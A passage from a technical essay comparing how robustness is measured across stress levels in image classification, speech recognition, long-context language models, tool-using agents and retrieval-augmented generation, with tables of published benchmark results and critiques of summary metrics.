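Computing a full curve is less of an obstacle than it was in 2020. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image. Once they had d(x) for every image, they could calculate robust accuracy at any budget without further attacks. Their sets of attacks use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries (passes through the network), while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 to test a single budget. RAG testers can't reuse results this way, because each new noise level needs a new set of answers.

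Scionis and colleagues tested 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They first ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets, below and above the benchmark value. Under ℓ₂, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking over this range. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places.

The result for the 17 defences is less dramatic than it sounds. At the benchmark's ℓ₂ budget, the defences ranked ninth to 13th scored within 1.6 points of each other, so a small change in score could move one of them several places. Twelve of the 20 had been trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ∞, only one pair of defences had curves that crossed beyond the benchmark budget.

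Some of the ℓ₂ reversals are too large to dismiss, though. The table compares robust accuracy at the benchmark budget with the Defense Optimality Index, which scores the whole curve. Both are percentages, and the labels are from the paper.

| CIFAR-10 defence | Trained against | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Place | Index | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ₂ | 77.1 | 1 | 82.0 | 1 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 70.3 | 5 | 59.5 | 8 |
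| C8 | ℓ₁ (sum of the changes) | 62.2 | 14 | 73.9 | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ | 58.9 | 15 | 60.4 | 7 |

C19 leads C8 by eight points at the benchmark budget, but C8 leads by 14 on the index.

The index starts from the area under the robustness curve:

area = ∫ R(ε) dε, from 0 to the budget at which no image survives

This area equals the average of d(x) over all images. For the five images with breaking points of 0, 1, 3, 3 and 10, it is 17/5, or 3.4. To get a standard of comparison, Scionis and colleagues take the largest d(x) that any defence in their pool achieves on each image, as if one ideal defence combined the best of them all. The index is then

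Defense Optimality Index = area of the defence / area of the ideal defence

An average of breaking points can hide how much the images differ. In the five-image example, the toughest image contributes more than half of the area. Suppose that defence A fails on every image at 0.6, while defence B fails on half of them at 0.2 and on the rest at 1.4. Their areas are 0.6 and 0.8. The ideal defence has an area of 1.0, so A scores 60% and B scores 80%. At a budget of 0.5, however, A classifies every image correctly and B only half.

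Like any area under a curve, the index gives equal weight to all budgets, in this case up to the one at which the last image fails under the best defence. Some of those budgets may be too large to matter in practice. Scionis and colleagues point out that the area does not show whether a defence is stronger against small or large changes, and they advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters to them. The index also depends on the pool. If a new defence improves the ideal one, the index of every older defence falls by the same factor. Their order stays the same, but scores from different pools are not comparable.

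Nor does one index cover all norms. The defence with the highest index on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ came 16th under ℓ₂.

### Ordinary corruption and its average

Most bad photographs result from weather or unsteady hands rather than attacks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to test classifiers under these conditions. It uses software to apply 15 types of corruption to ImageNet pictures, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, at five severities each. The test measures typical rather than worst-case performance, because the corruptions are not chosen to fool a particular classifier.

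For each type of corruption, they add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The division stops the hardest types from dominating the result. The mean of the 15 corruption errors is the headline score.

Suppose one classifier has error rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% from the mildest to the worst fog, and another has 44, 47, 50, 53 and 56%. Both average 50%, so they get the same score, even though the first is better in light fog and the second is better in thick fog. Reporting only the average over the five levels can therefore hide the fact that the two error curves cross.

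Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as expected accuracy over corruptions, weighted by their approximate frequency in the world. This is the same as the weighted sum R(x) · p(x). Their score, however, gives equal weight to all five severities and, after the division by AlexNet's errors, to all 15 corruption types.

They also propose a relative score, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before the division. On this score, robustness barely improved from AlexNet to the later ResNet-50. Mean corruption error fell from 100 to 76.7, but clean error fell much further, from 43.5% to 23.9%.

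Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) made the changes more realistic in *CNS-Bench* by using an image generator to add 14 kinds of change, such as snow or a painting style, in gradual steps. They tested more than 40 classifiers. With the painting style, a standard vision transformer was the best of the compared designs at a low scale but fell behind at high ones. With the cartoon style, the designs ranked in the same order at every scale. They recommend reporting accuracy at each scale instead of a single average.

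Classifier failures built up gradually as snow increased, but in the cartoon style many appeared at once at a scale of 1.5, possibly because "comic book" is an ImageNet class and a very cartoonish dog may get that label. A tester who saw only the curve could mistake this effect of the label set for a general weakness.

### From artificial changes to natural ones

A curve over artificial corruptions helps predict real performance only if models that resist those corruptions also resist natural changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 models and 213 test conditions. One natural test was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

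For ordinary models, accuracy on the old photographs almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the new ones. A more accurate model therefore looks more robust even if it has no special resistance to change. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the new set minus the accuracy expected from its score on the old one. If the trend predicts 64% and a model scores 66%, its effective robustness is two percentage points.

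Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For norm-bounded attacks, the correlation was −0.05. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation, so either score is of little use for picking the model that will be most robust on new photographs.

There were exceptions. Models trained against attacks were more consistent across neighbouring video frames than their accuracy predicted, by 6.7 points on one set of videos. But the training had lowered their accuracy so much that they still did worse there than comparable models without it. Some robustness training also helped on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects. Larger and more varied training data helped on several natural tests, but not in every model, and on ImageNetV2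 it reduced the accuracy loss only from 8.6 to 7.5 points at best.

A newer study looks more encouraging. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. Average performance under 15 artificial corruptions correlated at 0.76 with performance on photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The researchers conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute overall.

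The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores without subtracting what clean accuracy predicts. Part of the 0.76 correlation may only reflect that better models do better on everything. The correlation also varied widely by condition. It was 0.87 between artificial and real snow but 0.35 between artificial and real fog. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, at 0.68. They tested only the middle severity, so they could not tell whether thicker artificial fog would have matched real fog better.

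Dünkel and colleagues made a similar check with one classifier. Its accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0. Fog reduced it the most. On real photographs of bad weather, the classifier did worse than at any scale they tried, possibly because those photographs also differed in quality and size. A user who relied on the artificial curve would have overestimated the classifier's accuracy on these photographs.

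Levels of difficulty also go out of date. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are now familiar to models trained on web images, which already include plenty of blur and compression. Recent models score near the top of the scale, but it is unclear whether they generalise better or have just seen the corruptions before. Li and colleagues therefore designed six new distortions, on which the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

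### How far the comparison with RAG holds

In both image classification and RAG, the ranking of systems can depend on the stress level. The risk of overfitting to one level should also apply to both. A developer who tunes a document filter at a noise ratio of 50% and reports its score at 50% runs the same risk as one who trains and tests a classifier at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The RARE test showed that artificial noise can be a poor guide to real noise in RAG, too.

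An image classifier's robust accuracy cannot improve as the perturbation budget ε grows, so its errors at two budgets bound its error at any budget between them. Risse and colleagues did not list a result at 6/255, for example, but their robust-loss network's error there must be between 57% and 73%. RAG testers can only assume such limits, because a generator may do better with more noise, and moderate contradictions can mislead it more than blatant ones.

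RAG noise also has no agreed measure of distance. For images, the ℓ∞ norm measures how far one picture is from another, even if Göpfert and colleagues are right that such norms only approximate what people perceive. Counting noise documents can't replace such a measure, because a harmless passage about Zimbabwe and a convincing lie would count the same.

A tester could adapt the worst-case test used on image classifiers to RAG by letting an attacker replace up to m of the ten documents with whatever text does the most harm. Every attack available at m = 2 would still be available at m = 3, so accuracy could not rise as m increased. This test would suit a company worried about planted documents. But the search would have to cover every text that fits in a document, and with no limit on content, accuracy might fall so far at m = 1 that testing higher values would add little. ImageNet-C is a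 closer model for ordinary retrieval errors because its corruptions, such as fog, are not chosen to defeat a particular classifier. Accuracy on ImageNet-C can also rise with severity.

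## Agents, speech recognisers and long inputs under graded stress

Retrieval noise has no agreed unit, but speech researchers measure background noise in decibels and often report results at several levels. Their tests therefore show how much a good scale helps and where it stops helping.

### Background noise in decibels

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. Researchers score it by its word error rate:

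word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words spoken

Because extra words count, the rate can exceed 100%. The usual measure of noise is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR in decibels = 20 · log₁₀(speech amplitude / noise amplitude)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has ten times the amplitude of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equal, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger. A tester sets the level by multiplying the noise recording by a constant and adding the result to the speech, so another laboratory can reproduce that level exactly.

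In *SQuTR*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested spoken search at several noise levels. They used software to read out 37,317 search questions in English and Chinese, then added noise from places such as metro stations, kitchens and cafés. On the English questions, the recogniser Whisper had a word error rate of 3.33% without noise, 4.10% at 20 dB, 4.48% at 10 dB and 7.75% at 0 dB. Twelve retrievers then searched with the transcripts. All of them did worse at 0 dB than with clean speech, but they ranked in the same order, probably because all twelve received the same transcripts with the same mistakes. A test at one level would therefore have been enough to choose between them.

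Speech recognisers can differ more. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports word error rates for two recognisers at seven levels of added music and noise.

| SNR (dB) | Parakeet | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.92 | 2.18 |
| 50 | 1.92 | 2.16 |
| 25 | 1.96 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.62 | 2.80 |
| 0 | 4.82 | 5.08 |
| −5 | 12.21 | 19.38 |

Parakeet's and Canary's error rates stay within 0.3 points of each other down to 0 dB but are seven points apart at −5 dB. Between 5 and 0 dB, both rise by just over two points. From 0 to −5 dB, Parakeet's rises by 7 points and Canary's by 14. The noise level alone doesn't show where a recogniser will break down, and a tester who stopped at 0 dB would have seen six closely matched pairs of scores and missed this gap.

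Which system does better can also change with the noise level on this scale. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) compares versions of the smallest Whisper model on Javanese speech. The version trained on clean speech makes fewer errors down to 10 dB, where its error rate is 72.2% against 73.2% for the version trained on noisy speech. At 5 dB the version trained on noisy speech does better, with 80.0% against 84.0%. Few people would use either at those error rates, so a reversal in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) matters more in practice. It compares Google's Gemini, which takes in audio directly, with a system that transcribes the speech with Whisper first. In judging whether a spoken text is positive or negative, Gemini was 2.0 points ahead on clean speech but 5.6 points behind with several people talking in the background at 0 dB.

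Decibels measure only the strength of the added sound. In *When De-noising Hurts* (2025), a study of medical speech, Whisper lost the most accuracy of four models, particularly under Gaussian noise (random hiss), while Gemini stayed fairly stable. *REMORA* (2026) reports that mild reverberation (room echo) did as much damage as substantial added noise. Reverberation needs a separate scale, usually the time the echo takes to die away.

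Speech researchers don't always report several noise levels either. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) describes noise settings of 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB but gives results only for 10 dB. One level was reasonable because the aim was to see whether a particular behaviour persisted under noise, and 10 dB was mild enough to leave the overall word error rate almost unchanged.

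### The noise people actually meet

Speech researchers also have measurements of p, the noise distribution, at least for some listeners. In *Reasons for ceiling ratings in real-life evaluations of hearing aids* (Schinkel-Bielefeld, Ritslev and Lelic, 2023), 17 experienced users spent two weeks wearing hearing aids that estimated the SNR. They also rated their hearing aids in the laboratory at SNRs from −10 to +20 dB. Less than 10% of the speech situations they met in daily life were at levels they rated poorly in the laboratory. An average that weighted every laboratory level equally would have underrated the hearing aids for these users.

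Other researchers use field data to choose their test levels. *Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls* tests at 20, 10 and 4 dB because earlier studies had measured everyday conditions for older adults with hearing loss. In noisy speech situations, 4 dB was the most common level.

The −5 dB level that separates Parakeet from Canary may therefore be rare, but it can still have a large effect on the comparison. If 95% of speech arrives at 10 dB and 5% at −5 dB, Parakeet's average word error rate is 2.7% and Canary's is 3.1%, and the noisy 5% accounts for almost three quarters of the gap.

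These field data come from small groups, and a phone in a moving car doesn't pick up the same noise as a hearing aid in a living room. Schinkel-Bielefeld and colleagues could not tell whether their participants rarely encountered bad conditions or avoided them. If people avoid places where their hearing aids work badly, a better hearing aid would change p as well as R. The same could happen with a RAG system whose users learn not to ask certain questions.

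*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) uses existing recordings without adding noise. It estimates how noisy each recording is with software, then plots the error rate against that estimate. The recordings therefore provide both the curve and the weights. But noisy recordings may also differ in other ways, such as how people speak in them, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

### Input length as a stress

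Testers can measure the length of a language model's input exactly, in tokens. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models at eight input lengths, from 8,000 to a million tokens, on tasks that include finding passages, understanding code and remembering conversations.

Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lost roughly the same number of points each time the input length doubled, so scores at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens would give a fair estimate of the score at 64,000. Beyond 128,000, the models diverged. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points by a million tokens. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, however, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4 to 54.4 and GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 7.0, drops that the scores at shorter lengths did not predict.

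Some of the drops occur because the input is longer than the model accepts. The test software then cuts out the middle, which may contain the evidence. An engineer can predict these drops from the model's specifications without running a test.

GPT-5.2 ranked fourth on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens but eighth over the full range of lengths. Up to 128,000 tokens, it scored 1.8 points more than Gemini 3 Flash, a lead within the margin of error. Over the full range, it scored 4.9 points less, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

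*ATLAS* also contains the best evidence for using a single level. Ranking the 26 models by their results at 128,000 tokens alone gives a correlation of 0.977 with the full ranking, while using 14.5% of the tokens. Testing at all five lengths up to 128,000 uses more tokens and does no better (0.976), whereas testing at 256,000 alone does better than all five together (0.987).

That agreement is easier to reach because part of the overall score comes from tasks with their own natural length and is identical in both rankings. The models also range from very weak to very strong, so even a rough test would put most of them in the right order. For a choice between close competitors, the correlation matters less than the fact that five models moved two or more places under the 128,000-token test.

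The full ranking also gives most weight to very long inputs. For most tasks, Huang and colleagues use the area under the curve up to a million tokens, and about 88% of that range lies above 128,000. A company whose inputs are mostly shorter should give more weight to the earlier part of the curve.

### Length or rivals

The effect of added text also depends on its content, which a token count doesn't measure. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five small models for the code. With neutral filler around the sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler was replaced by an equal length of statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code, the model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

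At a fixed length of 2,048 tokens, the model's probability of the correct code fell to about a quarter of its original value with one rival code, about a tenth with two, and about 3% with six or more (averaged on a logarithmic scale). The first rival caused the steepest loss, whereas in Magic Mushroom's single-hop test the steepest loss came when the last gold document was removed. A curve measured under one of these stresses is therefore a poor guide to the shape of the curve under the other.

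Liu's results also cast doubt on earlier evidence that length does harm by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* included tests in which extra tokens took up positions in the input but the model could not attend to them. When Liu hid the neutral filler in this way, accuracy at 32,000 tokens was 48% to 54%, compared with 96% to 99% when the same filler was visible, so hiding the text caused the drop in this task. Length can still hurt on other tasks, as visible blank space lowered the same model's score on exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens.

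Counting distractors avoids some of these problems, but it does not always produce a predictable curve. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to find a fact among 100 to 1,000 other sentences, several of which stated false values in the same phrasing. It was right in ten trials out of ten with 100 sentences and in eight out of ten with 300, 500 and 1,000. They fitted a smooth decline of the form

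accuracy = a + (1 − a) · qᴺ

where N is the number of sentences and a is the floor. The fitted curve gives 93%, 85%, 81% and 78% at the four levels, while the measured scores look more like a single step. With ten trials per level, even the difference between 100% and 80% could be due to chance, so the data cannot settle which shape is right. Ghaffari and colleagues recommend a denser sweep with more trials.

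Their other experiment kept the number of records at 300 and changed their content. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated or described people with the same surname as the person in the right record. It scored 88.9% when the other records had the same format as the right one but described different people. Name similarity did not make the task harder, so it would not work as a stress scale here.

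Prediction looks more promising in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), which adds between one and 15 irrelevant statements to mathematics problems. The error rate roughly follows a power law:

error rate ∝ m^δ

where m is the number of irrelevant statements and δ grows with the number of reasoning steps. On problems with five steps, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen. Treating the remaining 57% and 81% as error rates gives δ ≈ 0.13 and a predicted accuracy of about 30% with five statements. That is a usable estimate between tested levels, provided that the new problems need as many steps. Far outside the range the formula breaks down, since it reaches an error rate of 100% at about 76 statements and keeps rising.

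### A reliability surface with six points

Besides searching, agents can call other software tools, for example to book a flight. Several things can go wrong at once, so Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, replaces the curve with a surface, R(k, ε, λ). It gives the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task when the wording of the instruction changes by an amount ε and tools fail at a rate set by λ. (This ε has nothing to do with the pixel budgets used for images.)

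| Variable | What it changes | Levels defined | Levels tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | Number of runs that must all succeed | Any whole number | 2 |
| ε | Wording of the instruction | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| λ | Tool failures | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 0.2 |

The measured surface therefore has six points, all at k = 2. Gupta's formula for its "volume" covers ε and λ from 0 to 1, but the tested corner is only 4% of that square. Two levels of λ are also too few to tell whether reliability falls steadily or suddenly as more tools fail.

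Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with two agent designs. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion also reviews its own failures. Each model ran 20 tasks at six settings, twice with each design, for 480 episodes. A separate test of fault types brought the total to 1,280.

The headline result is that rewording lowered Gemini's success rate by 8.8 percentage points, from 96.88% (155 of 160 runs) at ε = 0 to 88.12% (141 of 160) at ε = 0.2. A drop is plausible, but the 160 runs repeat only 20 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could have a large effect. GPT-4o had three fewer successes than Gemini at ε = 0 and one more at ε = 0.2. The curves therefore cross, but the differences are too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

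Another problem with the ε scale is that moving from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the kind of stress as well as the amount, much as the severity labels in RAGStress did. Light rewording (0.1) swaps synonyms and changes date formats, while medium rewording (0.2) adds irrelevant information and mid-task corrections. λ has a clearer meaning, because at 0.2 about 15% to 20% of tool calls fail. A company could measure its own failure rate to see which λ applies. But the type of failure may matter too. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs when tools only timed out, and in 75 of 80 when tools only refused calls for exceeding a usage limit, though a difference this small could be chance.

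### Task duration as the stress

Khanal and colleagues, whose slope measure appeared among the summary numbers, use task duration as the stress. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, sorted by how long a person would need to complete them. Each model ran every task three times with each of two agent designs, which produced 23,392 completed episodes. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded with ReAct.

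| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 66.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 47.5 | 22.2 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 44.4 | 37.4 | 54.5 |
| Mean of all ten | 76.3 | 59.8 | 50.5 | 52.1 |

GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place on the shortest tasks to fourth on the longest. Chance could explain its one-point lead over MiniMax on the shortest tasks but not its 16-point deficit on the longest. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were about equal on tasks of up to half an hour but 20 points apart on the longest, so a buyer who tested only short tasks would have missed a large difference.

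The average rises slightly at the end, which a reliability function from engineering does not allow. If a machine fails at a constant rate r, its probability of surviving for a time t is

R(t) = e^(−rt)

and a job n times as long has the original reliability raised to the power n. Khanal and colleagues use this rule as a baseline and conclude that agents decline faster. They assume that tasks in the 30–120 minute group are about four times as long as the shortest ones, which predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, for Qwen3 30B. It scored 22.2%. But by human time those tasks are at least six times as long, which predicts 19% at most, and the model did slightly better than that. For tasks over two hours, at least 24 times as long as the shortest, the rule predicts no more than 17% for DeepSeek V3. It scored 79.8%. Whether agents decline faster or slower than the rule predicts therefore depends on the unit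 of length.

The time a task takes a person is a doubtful measure of its length for an agent. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same duration need 15 to 25. On a score that gives partial credit, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The duration groups also contain different tasks, so a difference between groups may come from the tasks themselves rather than their length. A noise sweep avoids this problem because it repeats the same questions at each noise level.

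### What each scale allows

| Field | Unit of stress | Stress met in use | What a curve supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Decibels, for added noise | Measured for some groups of listeners | Comparison between laboratories; estimates for those listeners |
| Image attacks | A norm, such as ℓ∞ | Depends on the attacker | Guaranteed limits between tested budgets |
| Long inputs | Tokens | Countable from a company's logs | Estimates between nearby lengths with similar content |
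| Agents | Share of failed tool calls; no common unit for rewording | Failed calls countable from logs | Estimates for one set of tasks and faults |
| RAG | Share or number of noise documents | Requires labelled retrieval results | Estimates for noise of the same kind |

Decibels give speech researchers an agreed unit, so two laboratories can test at the same level. The hearing-aid recordings supply the distribution of levels, which shows how much weight a result at −5 dB deserves. Companies that run long-input systems are in almost the opposite position. They can count the tokens in every request, but one request may contain no rival statements while another of the same length contains a dozen.

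RAG testers can measure their noise distribution by labelling retrieved documents, much as hearing-aid researchers did by logging signal-to-noise ratios. But they still lack a unit of noise that would let a company safely weight another tester's results at each noise level by how often that level occurs in its own system.
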